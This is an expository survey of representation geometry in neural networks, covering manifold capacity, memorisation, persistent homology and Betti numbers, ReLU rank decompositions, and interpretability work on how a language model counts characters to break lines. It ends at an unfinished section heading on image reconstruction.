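In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) used capacity to find where a network memorises wrong labels. They randomly relabelled some of the training images, in some runs half of them, and trained each network until it fitted nearly all the labels or had completed 1,000 passes through the data. The most detailed results come from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

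Capacity was calculated twice for the relabelled images, with the same representations grouped first by random label and then by true category. With 50 images per group, unrelated points would have a capacity of 2/50, or 0.04.

When the network was at its most accurate on test images, capacity for the random labels was still close to 0.04. Capacity for the true categories rose in the later layers, about as much as it did for test images. The network therefore grouped a cat labelled "dog" with the other cats, even though it was being trained to answer "dog". By the end of training, the last layers had a much higher capacity for the random labels, whose manifolds had shrunk in radius and dimension, and a lower capacity for the true categories. The early layers had barely changed.

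To test the role of the late layers, Stephenson and colleagues took the VGG-16 after 1,000 passes and reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training, leaving the others unchanged. Resetting only the last convolutional layer, which has three layers after it, restored test accuracy to more than 90% of the best level the network had reached during training. Resetting an early layer did not help, and the further back they reset it, the lower the accuracy.

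Resetting the weights gives stronger evidence than a change in capacity, because it shows that later changes to one layer's weights caused much of the lost accuracy. It doesn't show that the wrong labels are stored only in that layer, since memorising them may take several layers working together. It also doesn't isolate radius or dimension as the cause, because resetting the weights changes everything the layer computes.

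Stephenson and colleagues attribute the late start of memorisation to how training examples combine. The label-dependent part of an update to a last-layer weight is an average over examples, each weighted by how far its activation deviates from the mean. Correctly labelled cat images tend to deviate in the same direction, so their contributions add up, while images that share only a random label deviate in different directions and nearly cancel. Early training therefore follows the correct labels. It is harder to explain why memorisation is concentrated in late layers, but the researchers rule out one obvious cause, that updates become too small in early layers.

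Memorisation lowered manifold dimension here but raised the TwoNN estimate in the later layers of Ansuini and colleagues' small network. These results are compatible because a flat boundary may meet a group of points in only a few directions while the points still scatter around one another in many others.

### Equal capacity, different geometry

Networks can reach high accuracy whether their hidden layers change a little or a lot during training. In *lazy* learning, the hidden layers stay close to their random starting weights and most of the learning happens in the last layer, while in *rich* learning the hidden layers develop features suited to the task. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied richness by changing the scale of the network's output, and found that richer training produced higher capacity. In two-layer networks trained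 on synthetic data, capacity distinguished the degrees of richness better than accuracy or the size of the weight changes did. They also prove that accuracy increases with capacity in a simplified two-layer network after one training step.

Networks increased capacity in different ways. As training of the two-layer networks became richer, both radius and dimension fell at first. In even richer training, the radius grew again while the dimension fell further. Under the rough formula, a lower dimension can offset a larger radius. A radius of 0.5 with a dimension of 20 gives a capacity of 0.25, and so does a radius of 1 with a dimension of 8. (Both pairs have R√D above 2.) Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, ended with about the same capacity whatever the structure of their starting weights, but their radii and dimensions differed, so capacity alone doesn't reveal how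 a network separates its categories.

The geometry can also change while accuracy stays flat. Chou, Le and colleagues identified at least four stages in the training of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, even though its accuracy levelled off quickly. The class manifolds first became more compact, then more aligned with one another, and then less aligned. Finally, their centres moved further apart in direction.

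### Compression and new categories

Training can make a network's categories so compact that the network loses differences needed for other tasks. Chou, Le and colleagues trained networks on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, froze their weights, and trained a new linear classifier on the networks' representations of CIFAR-100. Richer training improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 up to a point, then sharply reduced it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop in this way.

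*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) examines a network's original categories for signs that it will do poorly on new ones. It uses a newer version of the capacity formula with an extra factor called utility, which lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 as categories collapse to points. Without this factor, the rough formula would give single points an infinite capacity instead of 2. Among networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, those with lower manifold dimension and utility did worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet categories.

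They then tried to predict which of two published sets of weights for the same architecture would transfer better to new datasets. Manifold dimension and utility gave a clear prediction for 14 of 20 architectures. Across nine datasets, these predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. However, eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet, and for the largest vision transformer the prediction was right on only one of the nine datasets. The two sets of weights also came from different training procedures, which could have affected both the geometry and how well the weights transferred.

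These findings qualify the earlier link between low last-layer dimension and low test error. That link concerned new images of familiar categories, where ignoring differences within a category helps. Some of those differences may matter when the categories are new.

### Capacity during training and reasoning

Capacity can reveal changes that accuracy doesn't show. In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones until much later, when its test accuracy rises abruptly. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking in tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. They found that the representations improved gradually before the jump in accuracy, while the final layer was still fitted too closely to the training examples. They attribute the delay in an earlier report of grokking on handwritten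 digits instead to an unusual training set-up that made the representations worse at first.

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked capacity through a language model's written reasoning. They gave 256 nested logical expressions, such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", to Ministral 3 8B Reasoning. At matching points in its answers, they grouped the model's representations by whether a given part of the expression was true. Capacity for that part rose sharply just before the model wrote its value, then fell, and rose again less strongly when a later step required the value.

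A trained linear probe could still identify the value long after capacity had fallen, so the information was still there, but separating it took more random dimensions. Chun, Polo and Chung suggest that the model makes a value easy to separate only while the value is needed, leaving room for other values. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The capacities they measured can't be compared with those of image categories, because they used only two groups and one fixed labelling instead of random splits.

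### Chosen categories, random splits and flat boundaries

The analyst chooses the categories, and the result depends on that choice. Stephenson and colleagues found opposite trends across the same layers when they grouped the same images by true labels and by random labels. Capacity measures how easy a proposed grouping is to separate, but it doesn't show which groupings the network uses. Many properties, such as an object's position and size, vary continuously instead of forming categories. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory to such properties and reports that the capacity for reading them out increases along the visual pathway of monkeys.

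The random splits also differ from most real tasks, which pick out one category from many. If only a small fraction f of single points has the label +1, capacity grows roughly as 1/(f |log f|). For one point in 1,000, capacity is over 100, compared with 2 for an even split. Chung and colleagues show that large class manifolds lose this advantage, so capacity for even splits may be a poor guide to how hard it is to recognise one category.

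The original theory is exact only for infinitely many units and categories in random positions. Cohen and colleagues tested it by classifying real representations directly, and the results agreed well with the theory. Measured capacity also stopped depending strongly on the number of categories once there were about 50. The newer version that Chou, Le and colleagues use takes the class manifolds in their measured positions and applies randomness to the projections and labels instead, so a small set of categories, such as CIFAR-10's, need not resemble a large random collection.

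Capacity still measures only how well flat boundaries separate categories. If one category forms a ring around another, no straight line separates them, but a later layer can separate them by computing distance from the centre. Low capacity in an early layer therefore doesn't mean that information about the categories is missing. Any flat boundary with a ring entirely on one side also has the filled disc with the same outer edge on that side, so capacity doesn't detect topological simplification such as the closing of a hole.

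## Holes and components: how layers change the topology of data

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, including the number of separate pieces and the number of holes. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) argue that classifiers work by reducing these numbers layer by layer, until the data in each category form a single piece without holes. Olah's 2014 blog post inspired their study.

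### Betti numbers

Mathematicians count pieces and holes with *Betti numbers*. β₀ is the number of connected components, β₁ the number of loops around a hole, and β₂ the number of enclosed voids.

| Shape | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| filled disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| flat ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| surface of a ball | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| surface of a doughnut | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The doughnut's surface has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube. Neither can shrink to a point without leaving the surface.

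For a shape built from points, edges and filled triangles, β₁ is the number of independent closed paths along the edges minus the number that triangles fill in. The number of independent closed paths equals the number of edges minus the number of points plus the number of connected components. Three points joined by three edges have 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 independent closed path, and filling in the triangle reduces β₁ from 1 to 0.

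### Persistent homology on a ring of twelve points

A finite sample is a set of isolated points, so it has one component per point and no holes. *Persistent homology* recovers the underlying shape by connecting the points at every scale. At scale ε, it joins each pair of points no more than ε apart and fills in every triangle whose corners are all joined, along with the higher-dimensional equivalents. It then records the scales at which each component or loop appears and disappears.

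Take twelve points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1:

| Scale ε | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.52 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.52 to 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| above 1.73 | 1 | 0 |

Neighbouring points are 0.52 apart, so they join into a loop at that scale. At 1.73, triangles whose corners lie a third of the circle apart cover the centre and close the hole. The loop lasts over a wide range of scales, which suggests it belongs to the underlying shape. Researchers usually attribute short-lived loops to chance gaps between sampled points. Naitzat and colleagues cite a theorem that a closely related construction gives the correct Betti numbers if the scale suits the manifold's curvature and the sample is dense enough.

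### A disc inside a ring

Suppose that one category fills a disc of radius 1 and the other fills a ring around it, between radii 2 and 3. No straight line separates them, and no continuous, reversible deformation of the plane can change that, because the deformed ring still surrounds the deformed disc. Tanh layers with two units and invertible matrices deform the plane in this way, so stacking them can't make the categories separable by a line.

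One solution is to add a dimension. The map (x, y) → (x, y, x² + y²) lifts every point to a height equal to its squared distance from the centre. The disc reaches a height of at most 1 and the ring starts at 4, so a plane at height 2.5 separates them. This map is reversible, and the ring keeps its hole.

Another solution is to fold the plane onto one quarter with the map (x, y) → (|x|, |y|). The sum |x| + |y| is at most 1.41 on the disc and at least 2 on the ring, so the line where it equals 1.7 separates them. Folding turns the ring into a quarter of a ring, so β₁ falls from 1 to 0. Naitzat and colleagues illustrate both solutions with two concentric circles. They suggest that ReLUs do the folding and wide layers provide the extra dimensions.

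But a ReLU network can separate the categories without closing the hole. A layer with the four units ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) is injective, since it applies the earlier injective map (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) to each coordinate. The four outputs add up to |x| + |y|, so a flat boundary in the four-dimensional space separates the categories. Classification therefore doesn't require a network to simplify the topology, and only experiments can show whether trained networks do.

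### Discs, linked rings and nested spheres

Naitzat and colleagues built three datasets with known Betti numbers, each with two entangled categories:

| Dataset | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|
| D-I | nine discs (9, 0) | a larger disc with nine holes, one around each small disc (1, 9) |
| D-II | nine solid rings (9, 9, 0) | nine solid rings, each linked with one of the first nine (9, 9, 0) |
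| D-III | nine hollow spheres (9, 0, 9) | a ball inside each sphere and a larger hollow sphere around it (18, 0, 9) |

Most of their networks had 15 units per layer and up to ten layers. They compared ReLU, tanh and leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. For each design, they trained at least 30 networks that classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points.

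Layers stretch some regions and shrink others, so a fixed distance would mean different things in different layers. The researchers therefore linked each point to its nearest 14 or 35 neighbours, depending on the dataset, and measured distance as the number of links between two points. They chose the number of neighbours and the scale so that the input data gave the correct Betti numbers, and kept both fixed for all layers.

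In nearly every network, each category ended as one component without holes. In a small ReLU network trained to detect five discs in a square, the discs formed five components after layer 2, four after each of layers 3 to 5, two after layer 6 and one after layer 7. On the three main datasets, Betti numbers fell fastest with ReLU, more slowly with leaky ReLU, and slowest with tanh, where they occasionally rose. The linked rings were the hardest to simplify, and some of their loops remained after many layers.

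A network's depth affected which layers simplified the topology. The first layers mostly changed distances and curvature, and the Betti numbers fell in later layers. In shallower networks, most of the drop happened in the last few layers. Naitzat and colleagues take this as a reason deep networks work better than shallow ones. The shallowest networks were also harder to train, and the comparison includes only those that trained successfully.

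The final Betti numbers are unsurprising, because training pushes all outputs for a category towards the same value. The speed at which the Betti numbers fall across the layers is more informative. Naitzat and colleagues propose that faster simplification explains why ReLU networks usually outperform tanh networks, but this experiment can't test that, since all its networks performed almost perfectly.

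### Reversible layers that seem to simplify data

A ReLU layer can collapse a complicated part of the data to a single point, as the circle layer did with a third of the circle. Tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, and a continuous map with this property can't change the Betti numbers of a closed and bounded set. Yet the measured Betti numbers fell in tanh networks too.

Naitzat and colleagues attribute this to rounding. Tanh approaches 1 for large inputs, and a computer eventually rounds the result to exactly 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, this already happens at inputs of 4 and 5, so the computer merges two points that exact tanh keeps apart.

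Squeezing can have the same effect on a finite sample without any rounding. Suppose a layer shrinks the vertical coordinate of the twelve-point ring to a tenth. The circle becomes an ellipse 2 wide and 0.2 high that still has its hole. But points on opposite sides are now at most 0.2 apart, while some neighbours along the ellipse are still 0.5 apart. The opposite sides therefore join before the loop can form, and only small loops appear, none lasting more than 0.04 on the scale. A much denser sample would make the hole detectable again. Counting links between neighbours doesn't prevent this error, because squeezing changes which points are neighbours.

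The linear steps can also merge points. In these tanh networks, the last layer reduces 15 or more coordinates to two. The solid rings of D-II are three-dimensional, so no continuous map can fit them into two dimensions without merging points.

Betti numbers fell faster with leaky ReLU than with tanh, even though leaky ReLU is also injective (dividing negative outputs by 0.2 recovers the inputs) and doesn't flatten out at large values as tanh does. Whether a function is injective therefore can't explain the full ranking. Squeezing and the linear steps probably contribute. Some image classifiers use reversible layers throughout.

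### Which parts of a layer can change topology

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides, and within each region it multiplies the input by a single matrix and adds a fixed vector. *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (Beshkov and Einevoll, 2024) sorts these regions by the rank of the matrix, the number of dimensions it preserves. The four sectors of the circle layer, for example, have ranks 2, 1, 1 and 0. If a region's rank is lower than the number of dimensions needed to hold the data, the network can merge points within it.

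A layer that merges points can make the data's topology more complex. If it collapses one arc of a circle to a point, the result is still a single loop. If it collapses two separate arcs to the same point, the result is a figure eight, which has two loops. Beshkov and Einevoll show that collapsing n separate arcs to one point produces n loops, while collapsing the whole circle leaves none.

In single layers with random weights, low-rank regions became rarer as the layers got wider relative to the input. To study the effect of training, the researchers trained a network with layers of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 units on MNIST. Before training, the digits lay in regions whose average rank was about half the layer's width. After the network was trained to over 98.4% accuracy, the average rank fell to about 7, the low end of a published range of 7 to 13 for the dimension of MNIST. Random noise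 images also moved to lower-rank regions, but their drop in rank was much smaller.

The task also matters. Beshkov and Einevoll trained networks to predict a smooth function of 20 variables, either exactly or rounded to a few levels. Training reduced the number of active units at a typical input when the function was rounded to two or three levels, which resembles classification, but increased it when the function was exact. Networks thus seem to use low-rank regions more when they have to discard distinctions.

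A low rank shows only that the topology could change. Beshkov and Einevoll can calculate the new Betti numbers only for regions of rank 0 or 1, because the result for higher ranks depends on the direction of the projection. For example, the shadow of a hollow cylinder is a ring from one angle and a filled shape from another.

Rank also does not detect the simplest fold, the map (|x|, |y|), which has full rank in each quarter of the plane but closes the hole by laying the four quarters on top of one another. In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) adds this second source of change, which he calls overlap. He proves that if the data within each region form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the overlaps alone determine the Betti numbers.

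Beshkov finds the overlaps by taking a data point in one region and searching another region for an input with exactly the same output. This test doesn't use distance or scale, so squeezing can't distort the result. On small synthetic datasets, he found that topology simplified much more gradually than Naitzat and colleagues had reported, which suggests that some of the sudden drops they saw came from changes in distance.

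The method has its own limits. It needs a good estimate of the input data's topology, and it treats every point in a populated region as a possible input. Describing all the regions also takes too much computation when inputs have many dimensions.

### Handwritten digits at three scales

With real data, nobody knows the correct Betti numbers in advance, so there is no obvious scale to choose. Naitzat and colleagues reduced MNIST images to 50 principal components and trained ten-layer networks to recognise zeros. They then added up β₀, β₁ and β₂ for the zeros at three scales. Each cell gives the total at the input, after layer 5 and after layer 10:

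| Function | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2.5 | Scale 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525, 145, 9 | 6, 14, 4 | 1, 1, 3 |
| leaky ReLU | 525, 16, 1 | 6, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| ReLU | 525, 6, 1 | 6, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

At the smallest scale, all three networks greatly simplify the data. At the largest, the zeros already form a single piece without holes at the input, so the networks have nothing to simplify. The ranking of the three functions is fairly stable, but how much the networks simplify the data depends almost entirely on the scale. A total of 525 probably reflects gaps between sampled images more than the topology of handwriting.

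Analysing all scales avoids this choice but takes more computation. A thousand points can form up to 166 million triangles and up to 41 billion of the tetrahedra needed to detect voids. In 2020, Naitzat and colleagues considered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet largely out of reach and doubted that anyone could determine the topology of all cat images in the foreseeable future. Researchers needed years to propose a shape even for patches of 3 × 3 pixels from photographs, and that shape, a Klein bottle (a closed surface with no inside or outside), is still disputed.

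### Larger image and language models

Later studies of larger networks mostly cover only components and loops. Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues (2024), in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality*, passed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images through a 104-layer ResNet. They divided the scale at which each loop disappeared by the scale at which it appeared, which gives a ratio that stays the same if the whole cloud is enlarged. The ratio is about 3.3 for the twelve-point ring. In every layer they examined, the logarithms of these ratios followed a distribution already known from many unrelated datasets. A few large holes would appear as exceptions to this distribution, so the result gives little sign of distinctive holes in these images. The researchers regard persistent homology as too computationally demanding for anything beyond exploration.

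Magai (2023), in *Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning*, avoided choosing a single scale by adding up the ranges of scales over which each category's components and loops persisted. The totals fell with depth in convolutional networks, barely changed in a vision transformer, and rose in poorly trained versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Layers therefore do not always simplify the data. But the totals also depend on the distances between points. For components, the total equals the length of the shortest tree that connects all the points, so halving every distance halves the total. As Magai notes, a fall may mean only that a category has become more compact.

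For text, the exact Betti numbers are as uninformative as the exact dimension, because the representations of finitely many texts are isolated points with no holes. If a model never gives two texts the same representation, these numbers are the same at every layer. Any loop in a language model's representations is therefore a pattern in the distances between texts at some scale. *TIPS* (2026) looks for such loops among the tokens of a single question and reports that the number of loops varies with the question and the layer, and can be zero.

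Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, followed four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning, which is further training to make them more helpful or less harmful. They computed components and loops from the last-token representations of 750 prompts. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, the pattern of loops changed more in the first third of training than it would have with the saved versions of the model in random order. Simple measures such as the cloud's total variance also detected the early change but soon settled, while the loops kept changing. The study measured change during training, not from layer to layer. Its results show that persistent homology can detect changes that simpler measures miss, but they do not identify a specific hole that fine-tuning opens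 or closes.

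## A counting task: tracing one curved manifold through a language model

Dimension, capacity and Betti numbers describe a whole cloud of representations, but they don't identify what its directions stand for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from one quantity, the number of characters in a line of text. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, computes and uses this number.

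The character count matters in text with lines of limited width, such as old emails, court rulings and source code. One of the paper's prompts ends with the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters. The limit is 50, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters and fits. The prompt never states the limit, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. It also has to learn how long each token is, because it receives tokens as arbitrary numbers.

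The researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

### One number in six directions

The *character count* at a token is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts it with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. The model could still store the count along a curve, just as a linear probe could read the number of each step on a spiral staircase from its height.

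To find the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 representations of all tokens with the same count, for every count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance in these averages. The averages form a curve resembling a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three. The curve's linear dimension is therefore about 6, but a single number gives the position along it.

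A second method led to the same curve. The researchers used a *sparse dictionary*, a large set of directions called features, to approximate each representation as a sum of a few features. Out of 10 million features, they found ten that follow the character count, each over a limited range. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so both are active at 50. The ranges widen as the count grows. Interpolating between the two or three active features closely reproduces the 150 averages. Dictionaries of other sizes had features with very similar ranges, so the ten are probably not an accident of one dictionary.

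The code is not exact. Probes that choose among the 150 possible counts have a typical error of 5 characters.

### Why the curve bends

A model can distinguish neighbouring counts reliably only if the distance between them exceeds the noise. If 150 counts lay on a straight line, its ends would be 149 such distances apart, and some representations would have to be very long. Transformers also repeatedly rescale representations to a similar length, so the counts would have to differ mainly in direction. A straight line spans at most 180° as seen from the origin, which averages about 1.2° per count. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them, but it would use 150 directions for one number.

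A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise. Suppose that count n lies on a circle of radius 1 at the angle θ = 2.4° × n, so that 150 counts go around once. Neighbouring counts are then 0.042 apart. Now add a second circle that turns five times as fast, and shrink both to keep the total length at 1:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2.

Neighbouring counts are now 0.15 apart, more than three times as far as before. The fast circle alone would put counts that differ by 30 in the same place, but the slow circle keeps them apart.

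As a side effect of the extra bends, the similarity between two counts falls and then rises again as they get further apart. In this code, their cosine similarity falls to about −0.1 when they differ by 15 and rises to 0.65 when they differ by 30. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Haiku and call it *ringing*.

Two simple models reproduce ringing. The first is the best five-dimensional approximation of 150 vectors arranged in a circle, each similar only to its neighbours. The second simulates 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its neighbours in the sequence and repels all the others. Both produce rippled curves. The models show that such a curve is a good solution when dimensions are scarce, but they don't show that Haiku learned one for that reason.

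### How the first layers count characters

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the preceding line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its attention therefore shows whether the current token is among the first few in the line or further along. Because tokens average about four characters, this gives a rough character count, which the head then corrects according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

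For example, one head in the first layer attends to the break for about four tokens, and during that time its output indicates a count of 5 to 20. After it stops attending to the break, its output indicates a count of about 40, or less if the recent tokens are short.

As the count grows, the output of each head in the first layer moves along a nearly straight line. The heads respond at different points in the line of text, so the sum of their outputs changes direction and traces a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

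### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku represents the width of each line on a second curve, at the line break that ends the line. Later attention heads compare the two curves. A head multiplies the current token's representation by one matrix to get a *query*, and each earlier token's representation by another matrix to get a *key*. The larger the inner product of the query and a key, the more the head attends to that key's token.

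Suppose that both numbers are angles on a circle, with count i at angle iα and width k at angle kα. If the head's matrices turn the count forward by εα, the inner product of query and key is

cos((i + ε − k)α).

Within one turn of the circle, the inner product is largest when the line width k and the character count i satisfy k − i = ε, so exactly ε characters remain. It depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so one head can work for lines of many widths. If both numbers lay along straight lines from the origin, the inner product would instead grow with i × k. A count of 40 would give 2,000 for a width of 50 and 3,200 for a width of 80, even though the first line has 10 characters left and the second has 40.

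Gurnee and colleagues found that some of Haiku's heads, which they call *boundary heads*, do something close to this rotation. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and each count best matches the width equal to it. After multiplication by a boundary head's matrices, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Because the calculation uses the head's own weights, it shows how the model transforms one curve to match the other.

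A single boundary head can't determine how many characters remain, because its response rises and then falls as the end of the line approaches and can have the same value at two distances. One head, for example, can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Haiku typically has about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Their combined output forms a curve in two dimensions on which each number of remaining characters has its own position.

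### Adding the length of the next word

Late in the network, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the representations at about 90% of the network's depth for every combination of characters remaining, i, and length of the next token, j. The averages vary with i and with j in nearly perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature.

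This arrangement makes the decision easy because a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. With i on the horizontal axis and j on the vertical one, that line is the diagonal, since a word fits whenever i is at least j. If 8 characters remain, "tin" fits because it needs 4, including its space, while "aluminum" needs 9 and doesn't fit, so the points (8, 4) and (8, 9) lie on opposite sides of the diagonal.

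The researchers applied the flat boundary from these averages to individual positions in real text. Given one position where a line break comes next and one where it doesn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the right word. They suspect an additional mechanism for words with several tokens.

### Changing the count inside the model

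A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the representations. In one experiment, they zeroed an early layer's activations along the main directions of the count subspace. Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Removing the two-dimensional subspace for the remaining characters had the same effect.

In a more precise experiment, the researchers subtracted the average representation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt in three early layers. Changing only the six coordinates of the count subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing the number of remaining characters also changed the prediction.

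Replacement is the stronger test, because it gives the model a specific wrong count and tests whether its output changes to match. But the replacement experiments used a single prompt, and they changed all six coordinates together, so they would also have worked if the count lay along a straight line within that subspace. The evidence that the curvature matters comes from the boundary heads, whose rotation needs more than one dimension.

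The researchers then used their account of the mechanism to design the equivalent of an optical illusion for the model. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", a marker in git diffs (listings of changes to files). Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length drew these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers also tried 180 different two-character sequences, and after most of them the line break was still the model's top prediction. The few with large effects were mostly code symbols, and many of these also strongly shifted the heads' attention. Finding such an unexpected failure by using the account is good evidence for it, although the symbols may also affect the model in other ways.

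### Circular codes for weekdays and months

In earlier work, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar features from sparse dictionaries and looked at the representations each group reconstructs. They found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each form a circle in calendar order.

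They tested whether models use such circles with questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. For each question, they moved the representation of the starting day or month to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the representation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole representation. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

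Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on Mistral's circle, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this interpretation and rejected it. In Llama-3.1-8B, stating the time of day shifted the representation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

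They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's representation along the circle. The model's predicted hour barely changed. Moving the representation the same distance off the circle, in a direction that separates early from late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved the representation along the circle in an early layer, later layers changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, and that the smooth curve through them is the researchers' interpolation.

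The circle's role in the calculation is also uncertain. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds weekdays and months with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, including 28 neurons shared by all these tasks. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which show that the model takes the starting day from a position on the circle, but not that it adds by moving around the circle.

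Both doubts apply less to the line-break study. Real text contains every count from 1 to 150, so the researchers measured 150 points along the curve and had little to interpolate. The boundary heads also perform a specific operation that depends on the curve's shape.

### What distance along the curve means

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a general theory of such curves. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999. They first assume that each value corresponds to exactly one direction in the representation space, and that this correspondence is continuous. A concept whose values form a circle then produces a closed loop, and one whose values form an interval produces a curve with two ends.

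Their second assumption is that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance d between them. Write it as g(d²), where g(0) = 1 and g decreases from there. Two vectors of length 1 with similarity g(d²) have a squared distance of 2 − 2g(d²), which for small d is about −2g′(0)d². A small step d in the concept therefore moves the representation by

√(−2g′(0)) × d.

The factor is the same everywhere, so when many small steps are added up, length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, however much the curve bends. Straight-line distance need not be, because a bend can bring two points that are far apart along the curve close together.

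The theory also suggests that the curve bends because this lets the next layer's initial linear operations produce nonlinear functions of the value it represents. Linear operations can only form weighted sums of coordinates. If a representation contains a value z, its square and its cube in separate directions, a weighted sum can produce any cubic function of z, whereas a straight line allows only multiples of z plus a constant. Both this reason and the one about separating neighbouring counts could apply to the same curve.

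In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect chronological order. Recent years are further apart, so length along the curve is not proportional to the number of years. Modell and colleagues got a nearly perfect fit (a correlation of 0.99) after they replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. They chose this scale after a linear one had failed, which makes the fit less convincing as a test. Haiku's curve for character count may be similarly uneven, since its features cover wider ranges at higher counts.

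### Finding the variable first

A dimension profile combines all the ways the sampled texts differ, and capacity doesn't show how later layers use a category. The line-break study traces one named variable from layer to layer through specific weights, then changes that variable to test whether the output changes accordingly.

The geometric approach requires researchers to identify the variable first. Gurnee and colleagues initially tried probes and interventions without the dictionary and made little progress. They didn't know that they had to distinguish the character count from the line width, or that the width is represented only at line breaks, and they first probed for a straight line. The sparse features helped them find the right quantities, but only after they had tested the features on texts with known line widths. They describe the approach as taking a lot of researcher time and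 hard to apply to concepts less clear-cut than a count. Modell and colleagues face the same problem, because their tests require a guess about the distances between a concept's values, which would be hard to make for emotions, for example.

The account is incomplete even for this task. The researchers don't know how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles uncertainty about the count. The causal evidence also comes from only one model, whose weights are not public.

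T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights, using text wrapped at 150 characters. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, so size alone does not explain the ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe recovered the count best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.79, and three principal components captured 97% of the variance between counts. The curve completed one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. But all the lines had the same width, so this experiment can't show whether the model represents the number of characters or the fraction of the line already used. T-Tech made no interventions, so its results support a counting curve in other models but not the rest of the mechanism.

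## Reconstructing images from the layers of a classifier

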